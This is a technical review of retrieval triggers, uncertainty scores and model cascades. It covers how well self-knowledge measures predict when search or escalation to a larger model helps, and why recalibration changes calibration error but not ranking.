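| AUROC for Llama being right without documents | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAGIN | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| SeaKR | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Average token entropy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
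| Lexical similarity | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.59 |

Average token entropy, one of the simplest measures, was the steadiest. It is calculated from the probabilities of a single answer and never scored below 0.62. In the routing tests by Wu and colleagues, however, entropy scored 0.49, no better than guessing. Those tests used other models and other kinds of task, so a measure that works for short factual answers may be useless elsewhere.

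No method in the table reached an AUROC of 0.80 on any dataset. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, cites a rule of thumb that a score needs an AUROC of roughly 0.80 before a single threshold on it is accurate enough to act on. The rule is about scores for the relevance of retrieved text, but the same reasoning applies to any score with a single threshold.

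SeaKR, which reads the model's internal states, has both the highest figure, on TriviaQA, and the lowest, 0.37 on 2WikiMultihopQA. The second score is worse than guessing, because SeaKR tended to rate the questions Llama could answer as more uncertain than the ones it couldn't. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that internal states may carry little information about what a model knows when a question is complex. That would explain a score near 0.5, but not one well below it. Reversing SeaKR's ranking would raise its score on 2WikiMultihopQA to 0.63 but ruin its results on TriviaQA.

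SeaKR's good ranking on TriviaQA also didn't improve its decisions about whether to search. It searched once on every question in the three single-fact datasets because its uncertainty was always above the threshold. The researchers had tried other thresholds and kept the original because it gave the best results. On Natural Questions, SeaKR had an AUROC of 0.64, but its accuracy was 0.406, below the 0.446 that Llama got without searching.

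### Good answers from a trigger near chance

DRAGIN, by contrast, had an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.58, yet it gave the best answers of any method on TriviaQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. Its yes-or-no decisions show that it treated every question as unknown, so it always searched at least once. Poor self-knowledge can't make such a system skip retrieval when the model needs it, but the system does make extra searches, and the documents may also do harm.

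Nearly all of DRAGIN's advantage over a single search on the harder questions seems to come from searching several times, which questions that combine two facts often require. IRCoT, which searches after each reasoning step without using a knowledge score, did about as well. It scored 0.454 on 2WikiMultihopQA, against 0.456 for DRAGIN and 0.374 for a single search on every question. On HotpotQA it was slightly ahead of DRAGIN, 0.438 to 0.430.

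DRAGIN needed 2.9 searches per question on 2WikiMultihopQA and IRCoT needed 4.4, so DRAGIN's trigger may still be useful. It was designed to find the moment in an answer when a fact is missing, whereas AUROC measures how well it separates known questions from unknown ones. The TriviaQA scores are harder to explain. IRCoT scored 0.608 there, about the same as constant searching, while DRAGIN scored 0.666. DRAGIN keeps the text written before the doubtful token, which may protect some of what Llama remembers, but its score is only 15 questions better than never searching.

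Moskvoretskii and colleagues didn't include random searching as a baseline, but its expected score can be calculated from their figures. Searching on a random 58% of Natural Questions would score 0.446 + 0.58 × 0.050 = 0.475 on average. Lexical similarity also searched on 58% of the questions and scored 0.512, so its choice of questions added about 3.7 points. On SQuAD, it searched on 96% of the questions and scored 0.318, about one point above the 0.307 expected from random searching.

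### What the correlation of 0.65 implies

The 27 uncertainty measures were tested with the same prompt, search engine and limit of one search, so only the trigger differed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ranked the measures by answer accuracy and by AUROC and found a rank correlation of 0.65 between the two lists. Measures that were better at recognising what Llama knew therefore usually led to better answers, but one ranking accounts for only about 42% of the variation in the other. EigValLaplacian and lexical similarity had the best accuracy, while average token entropy and a variant of entropy that gives more weight to the relevant words had the best AUROC.

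The researchers attribute the difference to how accuracy and AUROC may react to needless searches and missed ones. Accuracy and AUROC also depend on different questions. On Natural Questions, documents changed the outcome for 27.4% of the questions, fixing 81 answers and spoiling 56. For the other 363, accuracy is the same whatever the trigger decides, but AUROC counts all 500. A measure can have a high AUROC because it's good at spotting questions that Llama gets wrong with or without documents, which doesn't improve any answers. Noise probably weakens the correlation too, because many of the measures differ in accuracy by only one or two questions.

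The correlation between accuracy and AUROC disappears when the systems also differ in how they search. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared the adaptive systems, with scores normalised within each dataset, and found a correlation of −0.02. So a paper that reports only better answers from a new trigger gives almost no evidence about self-knowledge, unless it compares the trigger with another in an otherwise identical system.

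### Stronger models

Llama 3.1 8B is small and old by 2026 standards. The closest update is a July 2026 test of stated confidence by Sah and colleagues, which used the same six datasets, also with 500 questions each. None of its three commercial services provided usable token probabilities, so it couldn't use the entropy measures that did best with Llama. Its search engine matched keywords in a small collection prepared for each dataset, between 6,299 and 17,687 passages, instead of all of Wikipedia.

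The table averages their published F1 scores over the six datasets.

| Model | Share of questions searched | Never search | Always search | Search by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.5% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 62.8% | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.9% | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

GPT-5.5's result provides almost no evidence about self-knowledge because, as on Natural Questions, the system skipped too few searches to account for the gain. Gemini's result is more informative because the system skipped more than a third of the searches and its answers were still slightly better on average than when it always searched.

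The results behind that average differ widely. On TriviaQA, the system searched on only 19% of Gemini's questions and 32% of Claude's, and it beat constant searching by 0.023 for Gemini and 0.036 for Claude. On Natural Questions, it searched on 45% of Gemini's questions and did worse than constant searching by 0.046, so Gemini's confidence was high on many questions where a search would have improved the answer. That loss and a gain for Claude on SQuAD were both statistically significant.

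On TriviaQA, constant searching lowered F1 slightly for Gemini (0.756 to 0.742) and Claude (0.606 to 0.599), and made no real difference for GPT-5.5. Llama had shown the same pattern, and skipping searches worked best for it on this dataset, which suggests that the dataset matters more than the strength of the model.

Each model needed its own confidence threshold. At a threshold of 1.0, the system would search on 99.2% of GPT-5.5's questions, 99.9% of Claude's and 62.6% of Gemini's, because Gemini often stated complete confidence and the other two almost never did.

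This study doesn't clearly show whether larger models have better self-knowledge. Its AUROC of 0.628 measures how well low confidence predicted that a search would help, so it isn't comparable with the figures for Llama. Stated confidence had a correlation of 0.28 to 0.31 with the quality of the final answer. For Llama, the correlation between average token entropy and a correct answer ranged from 0.15 to 0.36 across the datasets. The comparison is rough because Sah and colleagues pooled all six datasets and scored the answers after any search, but these correlations don't suggest a large improvement. Using confidence to decide when to search also left a wide gap to the oracle. It gained 0.016 of the 0.056 difference between always searching and the oracle, or 29%, and part of that is the GPT-5.5 gain.

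Dey and colleagues' preliminary results with a weaker model, Llama-2 7B, were more favourable. On Natural Questions, their semantic-entropy trigger gained 5.9% over never searching and 3.3% over always searching, both statistically significant. With Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy gained almost as much over never searching, 5.8 points, but only 0.8 points over always searching.

Models that decide for themselves when to search may have different weaknesses. Xie and colleagues found that unnecessary searching was more pronounced in complex reasoning models and deep research systems, got worse with noisy search results, and built up over the turns of a conversation. Results on mathematics are more encouraging. In *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a model that could choose when to retrieve did so on only 92 of 1,319 school problems from GSM8K, and its decision not to retrieve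 was a good sign that its answer was right. On a harder set, it retrieved more often as the problems got more difficult. The decision may therefore reflect how hard a problem looks, which a difficulty baseline could also detect.

### What one model and one search engine can't show

Moskvoretskii and colleagues list their use of one model and six standard datasets as limitations. A larger model can answer more questions without retrieval, so documents can correct fewer of its answers and spoil more of them. A trigger that is hardly worth using with Llama on SQuAD could therefore be valuable with a model that already answers half the questions correctly. Testing one model also cannot show whether SeaKR's reversal on 2WikiMultihopQA comes from the method, the questions or Llama itself.

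The search engine matters just as much. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark for retrieval methods, tested the same Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The model got 55% right without documents, 31% with a retrieval method called FiD and 66% with one called Fusion. The best trigger would therefore almost never search with FiD but would search most of the time with Fusion. This means results with BM25 can't show which triggers would give the best answers with a better search engine, or how much room for improvement any of them would have left.

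## Do better-calibrated scores lead to better decisions?

Language models tend to be overconfident, as GPT-5.5 was in the test by Sah and colleagues. A designer can recalibrate a model's scores without retraining it by grading a sample of its answers, finding how often it is right at each level of confidence, and replacing the original scores with those figures. Whether this improves decisions depends on what the system does with the score.

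Temperature scaling and isotonic regression are two common ways to recalibrate scores. Temperature scaling converts each score to log-odds and divides them by one number fitted to the graded answers. Dividing by 4.35, for example, turns a confidence of 0.90 into 0.62. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Suppose a model is right on 40% of the answers it scores 0.6, 60% of those it scores 0.7 and 50% of those it scores 0.8, with equal numbers in each group. Accuracy falls from the second group to the third, so isotonic regression merges them and gives both a score of 0.55.

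### Why recalibration leaves the ranking unchanged

Let *s(q)* be the score of query *q*, and let *g* be any strictly increasing recalibration. For any two queries *a* and *b*,

*s(a) < s(b) exactly when g(s(a)) < g(s(b)).*

Sorting the queries from lowest score to highest therefore gives the same list before and after recalibration. A system that escalates a fixed share of queries, starting with the lowest scores, escalates the same ones and returns the same answers at the same cost. The AUROC also stays the same because it depends only on the order, but the ECE can change a great deal.

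Isotonic regression can give queries with different original scores the same calibrated score, so its map is not strictly increasing. If the escalation budget runs out partway through a group of tied queries, the system needs another way to choose among them. Breaking the ties by original score restores the original decisions.

*What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured ranking and calibration separately in a system where three copies of a model work on a problem together. In each round, every copy proposes an answer and states its confidence, and the most confident copy speaks next. The system uses confidence to choose among candidate answers to the same question, not between a small model and a large one, but the argument about order still applies. The main test used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, on 4,181 olympiad-style mathematics problems.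 Its average confidence was 79.0%, but 51.8% of its proposed answers were right.

Isotonic regression reduced the ECE from 0.278 to 0.008 on held-out questions. The AUROC barely changed, going from 0.721 to 0.720. The researchers then repeated the test with a second model, Gemma-4-31B, and with multiple-choice biology questions. The last two columns compare two ways of choosing the speaker, using the original scores.

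| Model and questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after | Most confident candidate is right | Random candidate is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, mathematics | 0.278 | 0.008 | 0.721 | 0.720 | 49.7% | 49.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, biology | 0.167 | 0.023 | 0.637 | 0.630 | 53.2% | 56.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B, biology | 0.438 | 0.008 | 0.537 | 0.540 | 39.9% | 45.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B, mathematics | 0.443 | 0.001 | 0.440 | 0.530 | 36.2% | 47.4% |

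Gemma's scores on mathematics had the lowest ECE after recalibration but still barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The original ranking was backwards, with an AUROC below 0.5, so choosing the most confident candidate was 11.2 points worse than choosing at random. A recalibration map that never decreases can merge misplaced scores into ties, but it can't reverse their order.

In the main test, the five fixed rules for choosing a speaker, including random choice and majority voting, scored within 1.1 points of one another. The oracle reached 54.9%, about five points above the best of them. The rules had few chances to pick a better speaker, because only 1,184 of the 11,122 decision points offered both a right and a wrong candidate. Jiang and colleagues didn't rerun the system with recalibrated scores, so the 1.1 points don't measure the effect of recalibration. A strictly increasing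 recalibration would not have changed which speakers were picked.

Even a better AUROC doesn't guarantee better decisions. The researchers also trained a router to predict which candidates were correct. Its AUROC was 0.806, well above the 0.721 of stated confidence, but it chose a correct candidate 49.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as the original rule. Its most useful input was the discussion round number, which helped it rank answers from different rounds. But the system only compares answers within a round, where that number is the same for every candidate.

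### Setting a threshold from prices

A designer who doesn't fix the escalation rate in advance can use prices to decide which queries to escalate, as in the expected-benefit rule. Suppose the large model is right 95% of the time on every kind of query, and calling it costs as much as a 20-point gain in accuracy is worth. The system should then escalate any query that the small model has less than a 75% chance of answering correctly.

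This works only if the score matches the small model's actual accuracy. If the model is right on only half of the queries it scores at 0.9, the system keeps those queries even though escalating them would gain 45 points of accuracy. Recalibrating the score to 0.5 fixes this. The queries stay in the same order, but the system escalates more of them. If the price of a call later halves, so that a gain of 10 points is enough, the designer can raise the threshold to 0.85 without a new experiment.

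In the audit by Jiang and colleagues, a threshold of 0.7 on the original scores kept 75% of the proposed answers to the mathematics problems, and 59% of those were right. The same threshold on the recalibrated scores kept 14%, of which 91% were right. Raising the threshold on the original scores would have kept nearly the same 14%, because recalibration hardly changed how the answers ranked.

A designer with graded examples can usually skip recalibration and instead try every threshold on those examples, keeping the cheapest one that is accurate enough. Recalibration also needs graded examples, so its advantage is convenience when prices change.

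Kotte (2026), in *UCCI*, makes a stronger claim for it. The task was to extract details such as the camera, lens and aperture from search queries in a photo management system. Kotte used 75,000 labelled queries, a small model with 4 billion parameters and a large one with 12 billion. The method has three steps:

1. For each token that the small model writes, the system takes the difference between the probabilities of its two most likely choices. The average difference, subtracted from 1, is the uncertainty score.
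2. Isotonic regression, fitted to 22,500 queries, turns this score into a probability that the answer contains an error.
3. The system tries different thresholds on another 15,000 queries and picks the cheapest one that reaches the target accuracy.

On the remaining 37,500 queries, UCCI reached the target F1 of 0.91 at a cost of 2.08 units per query. The large model alone cost 3.02 units per query and had an F1 of 0.932. Kotte reports a 31% saving.

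The saving is overstated because the cost formula counts only the large model for an escalated query, even though the small model has to answer first to produce the score. A cost of 2.08 implies that the system escalated about 53% of the queries. The table adds the missing cost of the small model for each method that Kotte tested at the same target.

| Method | Reported cost | Implied share escalated | Cost including the small model's answer |
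|---|---|---|---|
| UCCI | 2.08 | 53% | 2.61 |
| Conformal prediction | 2.18 | 58% | 2.76 |
| Threshold in the style of FrugalGPT | 2.24 | 61% | 2.85 |
| Entropy threshold | 2.31 | 65% | 2.96 |
| Always use the large model | 3.02 | 100% | 3.02 |

With that cost included, UCCI saves about 13%, and the entropy threshold saves almost nothing.

UCCI is still the cheapest of the cascades, but calibration probably isn't the reason. The conformal method, which uses graded examples to set a threshold that limits errors, works from the same token differences without recalibrating them, so it ranks queries in the same order as UCCI, apart from ties. Two methods that rank queries the same way and reach the same accuracy should escalate about the same queries. The gap between 2.08 and 2.18 more likely comes from where each method set its threshold. The entropy threshold uses a different signal, so comparing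 UCCI with it doesn't isolate the effect of calibration either. That would require comparing UCCI with a threshold on the original token differences, tuned on the same 15,000 queries.

Kotte also proves that a threshold on the calibrated error probability is cost-optimal. The proof assumes that the large model is equally accurate whichever queries it receives. If its accuracy is *α* and the small model's chance of error is *p*, escalating a query gains

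*α − (1 − p),*

which rises with *p*. The cheapest way to reach a target is therefore to escalate the queries with the highest *p* first and stop when the system is accurate enough. This argument depends on the order of the probabilities and not on their values, so it supports a threshold on the original score equally well.

The main assumption held up in Kotte's test, where the large model's F1 was 0.928 on escalated queries and 0.932 overall. Other figures are less reassuring. UCCI's ECE fell from 0.12 to 0.03, but Kotte measured this on the same queries used to fit the map. UCCI's F1 was also lower at a cost of 2.08 than at 2.00, although the extra calls to the better model should have raised it.

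### Promising a maximum loss of accuracy

A designer may want to promise that routing will lower accuracy by no more than, say, two points compared with always using the large model. Calibrated scores can be used to estimate this loss, since about 5 in 100 answers scored 0.95 should be wrong. To guarantee that limit, the designer also has to allow for chance variation in the sample of graded answers.

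Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, set such a threshold by running both models on a set of graded questions. For each of 102 possible thresholds, they measure the share of questions on which the system would keep the small model's wrong answer when the large model was right. The system can lose at most this much accuracy, because questions that only the small model gets right reduce the loss. They then calculate an upper limit on the true share at each threshold, with a 95% chance that all 102 limits hold, and choose the lowest threshold whose limit is within the tolerance.

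With about 2,400 graded questions and a tolerance of 2%, the observed share has to be roughly 1.1% or less. The guarantee comes from the graded questions, so it doesn't require a calibrated score. A score that ranks answers badly only makes the system escalate more.

The researchers used this procedure to test CalibSFT, an extra training stage for models that output a confidence score. They had found that three open models gave scores below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. Reinforcement learning can reward accurate confidence, but only for scores the model produces. If a model almost always outputs 0.95, training has few chances to reward it for outputting 0.3.

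CalibSFT therefore teaches the model to use the whole scale before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers draw 50 answers to each training question and give each answer a target confidence. The target is the average of the share of the 50 that are right and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it's right and 0 if it's wrong. If 30% of the answers to a question are right, the right ones get a target of 0.65 and the wrong ones 0.15. They then fine-tune the model on equal numbers of answers for each target value.

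The routing test used 4,828 mathematics questions from eight benchmarks in the same field as the training data. Qwen3-8B was the small model and Qwen3.7-Flash the large one. In each of ten random splits, half the questions were used to set the threshold and the other half for testing. The table gives the share of questions escalated to the large model, without and with CalibSFT, for four reinforcement learning methods.

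| Method | 1% tolerance, without → with | 2% tolerance, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 65.0% → 60.3% | 45.9% → 39.2% |
| ReDoubt | 67.4% → 55.3% | 43.1% → 36.3% |
| CoCA | 98.7% → 71.7% | 98.7% → 51.2% |
| DCPO | 82.9% → 77.4% | 82.9% → 33.3% |

DCPO at 2% had the largest drop. It used 43.5% fewer large-model tokens than escalating everything, up from a 5.6% reduction, and its accuracy was 82.8%, about the same as the large model alone (82.6%). The average drop at 2% was 27.7 points, but the drops were almost 50 points for CoCA and DCPO and about 7 for the other two.

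When used without CalibSFT, CoCA and DCPO each escalated the same share of questions at both tolerances, probably because their scores clump together. On the mathematics benchmarks, DCPO gave its most common confidence value to 59% of its answers, and three values covered 81%. Lowering the threshold past such a common value accepts a large group of answers at once, which can exceed the tolerance even when accepting a smaller group would not. After CalibSFT, the most common value covered only 22% of answers, so the designer had many more escalation rates to choose from.

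DCPO's ranking also improved, with average AUROC on these benchmarks rising from 0.782 to 0.851, while its ECE fell only from 0.122 to 0.104. Better ranking and more varied scores therefore explain the fall from 82.9% to 33.3% more plausibly than better calibration within each benchmark does.

Before reinforcement learning, CalibSFT improved calibration but worsened ranking on general-knowledge and reasoning questions unlike the mathematics in its training data. The ECE fell from 0.469 to 0.255, and the AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612. Reinforcement learning afterwards raised the AUROC above 0.71 for four of the five methods tested.

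### Pooling different kinds of query

The proof about order assumes the system applies the same recalibration to every query. Recalibrating each kind of query separately can change the order, which can change the decisions.

Suppose a system receives 100 trivia queries and 100 queries about tax law. The small model gives every trivia query a score of 0.85 and gets 85 right. It gives every tax query 0.90 and gets 50 right. The large model is always right, and the budget allows 100 calls to it.

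The system escalates the queries with the lowest scores first, so it sends all the trivia queries to the large model and fixes 15 errors. Any strictly increasing recalibration of all the scores keeps the trivia queries below the tax queries and gives the same result. Recalibrating each kind of query separately leaves the trivia scores at 0.85 and moves the tax scores to 0.50, so the system escalates the tax queries instead and fixes 50 errors.

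| Policy | Trivia escalated | Tax queries escalated | Errors fixed | Accuracy over all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 100 | 0 | 15 | 75% |
| One strictly increasing recalibration | 100 | 0 | 15 | 75% |
| Random choice | 50 on average | 50 on average | 32.5 on average | 84% |
| Separate recalibration | 0 | 100 | 50 | 92.5% |

The original scores do worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.30. Separate recalibration raises the AUROC to 0.70. Isotonic regression on the pooled queries would give all 200 the same score, 0.675, because accuracy falls as the score rises. The ECE would then be zero, since 67.5% of the answers are right, but the system would have to choose at random.

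Recalibrating separately for each kind of query works because the score leaves out information about the kind. The system must recognise the kind, and the designer needs graded answers for each one. With 50 graded tax queries, an accuracy estimate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. That is precise enough to distinguish accuracy on tax queries from accuracy on trivia, but not to distinguish two kinds with similar accuracy.

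CalibSFT may have helped routing partly in this way, because the routing test mixed eight benchmarks of very different difficulty. The correlation between DCPO's average confidence on a benchmark and its accuracy there rose from 0.669 to 0.996 after CalibSFT. Lower confidence on the harder benchmarks would send more of their questions to the large model, as with the tax queries.

The same problem arises when a system compares scores from two models. Suppose the small model's confidence is 0.80 on queries that it gets right 60% of the time, while the large model's estimated confidence is 0.75, which matches its accuracy. A system that compared the two scores directly would keep the small model's answer, although the large model is more likely to be right. Warren and Dras, whose cascade uses both signals, point out that the two can't be expected to share a scale, so they train a classifier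 on graded examples to combine them.

### Training the small model to separate its answers

Some methods that researchers describe as calibration mainly improve ranking. *I Know What I Don't Know* (Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2025) presents Gatekeeper, which fine-tunes the small model to be more confident when its prediction is right and to spread its probability evenly over all the possible answers when it is wrong. With 100 image categories, an even spread would give each about 1%. A setting called α controls the balance between the two goals, and a low α puts more weight on reducing confidence in wrong predictions.

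The researchers tested Gatekeeper on image classifiers, image-text models, and language models, with Gemma 2B as the small language model and Gemma 7B as the large one. They measured how much the confidence scores of right and wrong answers overlapped, how accurate the small model was, and what share of the possible gain over random escalation the system achieved. The overlap shrank at low α and escalation improved, so Gatekeeper improves ranking, but none of the three metrics measures calibration.

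After tuning, the model's share of the possible gain rose sevenfold on the easy part of ARC, a set of school science questions, and tenfold on the hard part. The share can't exceed 1, so the untuned model achieved at most about a seventh of the possible gain on the easy part and a tenth on the hard part. Large multiples are easier to reach from such a low base. Prompting the model to answer with low confidence when uncertain, or to reply "N", didn't reliably help.

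Gatekeeper's improvement comes with a drop in the small model's accuracy at low α, which Rabanser and colleagues describe as the model unlearning hard queries to concentrate on easy ones. The drop also makes their measure of escalation hard to interpret, as an invented example with a large model that is right 80% of the time shows.

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Small model's accuracy | 60% | 52% |
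| System, escalating a random 20% | 64% | 57.6% |
| System, escalating the best 20% | 70% | 63.7% |
| System, escalating 20% by confidence | 65% | 62% |
| Share of the possible gain | 17% | 72% |

The share of the possible gain quadruples, but users get worse answers. A designer should therefore compare whole systems by their accuracy at the same cost.

Training can also damage calibration and ranking. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a version of itself that has extra information, such as the correct solution. One form of this training raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on science questions from 31.0% to 49.1%. The model also learned to sound as certain as a version that could see the solution, and its average confidence rose from 0.897 to 0.972.

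If a model gives almost every answer a score near 1, its scores are of little use for ranking the answers. AUROC partly hides this because it counts a tie as half a success. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure, the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, with no credit for ties. A model that gives every answer 1.0 has an AUROC of 0.5 but scores 0 on this measure. Before any distillation, Qwen3-8B scored 0.307 on it for the science questions.

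Their remedy is to replace the confidence in each training example with the model's own success rate on that question. With the same form of distillation, this lowered average confidence from 0.972 to 0.382, about 12 points below the model's accuracy. Unlike recalibrating the finished scores, this training can change the ranking, because the new target depends on the question and not just on the old score.

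### Overconfidence in retrieval decisions

The same argument applies to retrieval triggers. If a designer trusts an overconfident score and has the system search only when it is below 0.7, the system will skip many searches it needs. Sah and colleagues avoided this problem by tuning the threshold for each model, and GPT-5.5's threshold of 1.0 compensated for miscalibration without changing any scores.

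Tied scores are harder to deal with. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the same threshold, so it must have stated complete confidence on every Natural Questions item for which the system skipped the search. Because these questions all had the same score, no threshold or recalibration of the stated confidence alone could have sent only some of them to search. The designer would need a second signal, such as the type of question or the agreement between several answers.

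Recalibration also can't explain why some uncertainty measures beat others in the comparison by Moskvoretskii and colleagues. They fitted classifiers that gave each measure its own cut-off, so its original scale hardly mattered. The differences in AUROC are differences in ranking.

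## What happens to retrieval triggers when the questions change?

In *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?*, Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested retrieval triggers on unfamiliar questions. For each of the 27 uncertainty measures, they fitted a classifier on one dataset, then used it to decide when to search on each of the other five. Doing this for all six datasets gave 30 pairs of training and test datasets. They compared each result with that of a classifier fitted on the test dataset itself.

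Little changed in a typical pair. Answer accuracy usually fell by less than 4%, and rose in some pairs. The share of correct decisions about whether Llama knew the answer fell much further in the worst pairs and never rose. The triggers also tended to search more often. All these changes are relative, so a 4% loss from an accuracy of 0.650 is 2.6 percentage points.

### Does extra searching hide the loss?

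Accuracy may have held steady because a trigger that has become worse at detecting what the model knows leads to more searches, and the extra documents keep the answers accurate. This can only work where searching more does little harm. The table averages the published accuracy changes over all 27 measures. The last column covers the five measures that the researchers examined most closely.

| Test dataset | Change in accuracy with a classifier from another dataset | Always searching compared with never searching | Share of questions searched with the dataset's own classifier |
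|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | −0.9% | +5.0 points | 58–88% |
| SQuAD | −4.2% | +13.6 points | 95–100% |
| TriviaQA | −3.8% | −2.6 points | 22–30% |
| HotpotQA | −2.9% | +12.4 points | 90–99% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | −1.1% | +5.6 points | 93–98% |
| MuSiQue | +4.3% | −0.6 points | 99–100% |

The explanation works for Natural Questions. The five measures scored between 0.498 and 0.512 there with their own classifiers, while searching on every question scored 0.496. A trigger could therefore lose all its ability to pick out known questions, and accuracy would fall by at most 3%.

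Using a classifier trained on another dataset fails on TriviaQA, where retrieved documents make more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. The five measures scored 0.640 to 0.650 with classifiers trained on TriviaQA, but the average loss from switching to a classifier from another dataset lowers those scores to between 0.618 and 0.624. Never searching scores 0.636, so a designer who made that switch would usually have done better without any retrieval.

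Extra searching can't explain the average loss of 4.2% on SQuAD either, because the triggers already searched on almost every question, and always searching scores less than 2% below the best measure. Some of the loss must come from classifiers that skipped searches Llama needed, and the same reasoning applies to HotpotQA. The classifiers responsible are most likely those fitted on TriviaQA, where skipping most searches was the right policy. Skipped searches probably also produced the gain on MuSiQue, which amounts to about two questions in 500.

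TriviaQA and Natural Questions were the only datasets where triggers could search much more often, because triggers already searched on at least 90% of questions in the other four. Going from 25% to 100% of questions on TriviaQA is a fourfold increase, enough to raise an average of percentage changes.

Much of the apparent stability can be explained without hidden compensation. In 12 of the 30 pairs, both datasets are among SQuAD, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. The best classifiers on all four search for almost every question. Because they hardly distinguish between questions, moving one to another of these datasets barely hurts its performance.

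### What the loss of self-knowledge measures

Moskvoretskii and colleagues describe a significant decline in self-knowledge after transfer. They measured self-knowledge by the share of correct known-or-unknown decisions, which depends on both the classifier's cut-off and how well the score ranks the questions.

A classifier fitted on SQuAD, for example, treats nearly every question as unknown, which is right about 82% of the time on SQuAD. It would be right about 36% of the time on TriviaQA, where Llama knows 64% of the answers, compared with roughly 72% for a classifier fitted there. Accuracy would halve even if the uncertainty score ranked the TriviaQA questions as well as before.

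If a trigger only compares a score with a threshold, its AUROC on a new dataset doesn't depend on which dataset was used to choose the threshold. Average token entropy had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.74 on all six datasets, so it carried some information about what Llama knows on each of them. Most of the measured decline is therefore probably due to a badly placed threshold, which a few graded examples from the new dataset could correct. This doesn't apply to measures that learn parameters from training data, because training on a different dataset also changes how they rank the questions.

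EigValLaplacian had the best average rank for answers on familiar questions but transferred worst of the five measures, with an average loss of 2.8%. Average token entropy had no average loss. Some of this difference may be luck, since a measure that ranked first partly because the test questions happened to favour it would tend to do worse on new ones. Among the purpose-built systems, Adaptive-RAG, whose classifier uses only the question, had the most stable answer accuracy.

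### Complexity as a predictor of transfer

The researchers also looked for a property of the scores that might predict how well they transfer. They fitted a logistic regression to each score and measured its complexity in two ways. Rademacher complexity is the average of how closely a family of functions can match random labels:

*R = average over random labels σ of [ the best achievable value of (1/n) × Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ].*

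Each σᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, and *h* is a function from the family. A family that matches random labels well can also fit chance patterns in the training data. The second measure, sharpness, is the largest curvature of the training error around the fitted parameters. Scores built on internal states came out as the most complex, followed by scores based on agreement between sampled answers, and then those based on token probabilities. The researchers conclude that scores built on internal states are harder to generalise.

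Their own transfer results don't support this. The three measures that use internal states calculate how far the model's activations lie from typical ones. Their accuracy changed by an average of +0.8%, −0.4% and −3.0%, while the changes for the token-probability measures ranged from −3.6% to +0.1%. The first two internal-state measures had little room to get worse, because with their own classifiers they triggered a search on every Natural Questions item and almost no TriviaQA item.

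Sharpness also depends on the units of the score. Multiplying every score by ten and dividing the fitted weight by ten leaves each prediction unchanged but makes the curvature a hundred times greater. Unless all the scores were on the same scale, part of the difference in sharpness could come from their units. The finding is also little evidence about hidden-state probes like those of Lugoloobi and colleagues, which learn to predict correct answers instead of measuring distances.

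### Mathematics

All six datasets consist of factual questions. *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs* tested the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, on mathematics, where a wrong answer more often comes from a bad method or a slip. The prompt let the model search a collection of mathematical texts or solved problems at any point in its reasoning, as Search-R1 can.

| Accuracy | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
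| Reasoning without search | 82.1% | 44.2% |
| One search before reasoning | 75.8% | 42.4% |
| Search when the model asks for it | 83.2% | 50.6% |

Letting the model choose gained 1.1 points on GSM8K, the school problems, and 6.4 on MATH-500, a harder set of competition problems. In one example, the model had to split a polynomial into its simplest factors. Without search, it assumed that x⁴ + 4 couldn't be factored and got the wrong answer, but it got the right one after looking up the factorisation.

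Such rescues don't explain the gains. The model was most accurate on the problems where it didn't search, with 84.2% right on GSM8K and 63.7% on MATH-500. The paper compares these with the 82.1% and 44.2% that the model got without a search tool, but those averages include the harder problems on which it chose to search. The published counts make it possible to compare the same problems:

| Problems | Number | Right without the search tool | Right with the search tool |
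|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, model didn't search | 1,227 | 82% | 84% |
| GSM8K, model searched | 92 | 79% | 68% |
| MATH-500, model didn't search | 306 | 53% | 64% |
| MATH-500, model searched | 194 | 30% | 30% |

On MATH-500, searching corrected 25 answers and made 25 others wrong, so the whole gain came from problems on which the model didn't search. On GSM8K, searching lowered accuracy. The researchers suggest that the benefit on GSM8K came from reflection triggered by a search, but such reflection can't help when the model doesn't search. A likelier cause is the prompt, which differed between the two conditions. The model always chose the most likely next token, so random variation in its wording doesn't explain the difference.

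The decision to search still gives some information about what the model can do. On MATH-500, the model searched on 49% of the problems it got wrong without the tool and 26% of those it got right. As a yes-or-no predictor of failure, the decision to search has an AUROC of 0.61. On GSM8K, the shares were 8% and 7%, and the AUROC was 0.51, hardly better than guessing.

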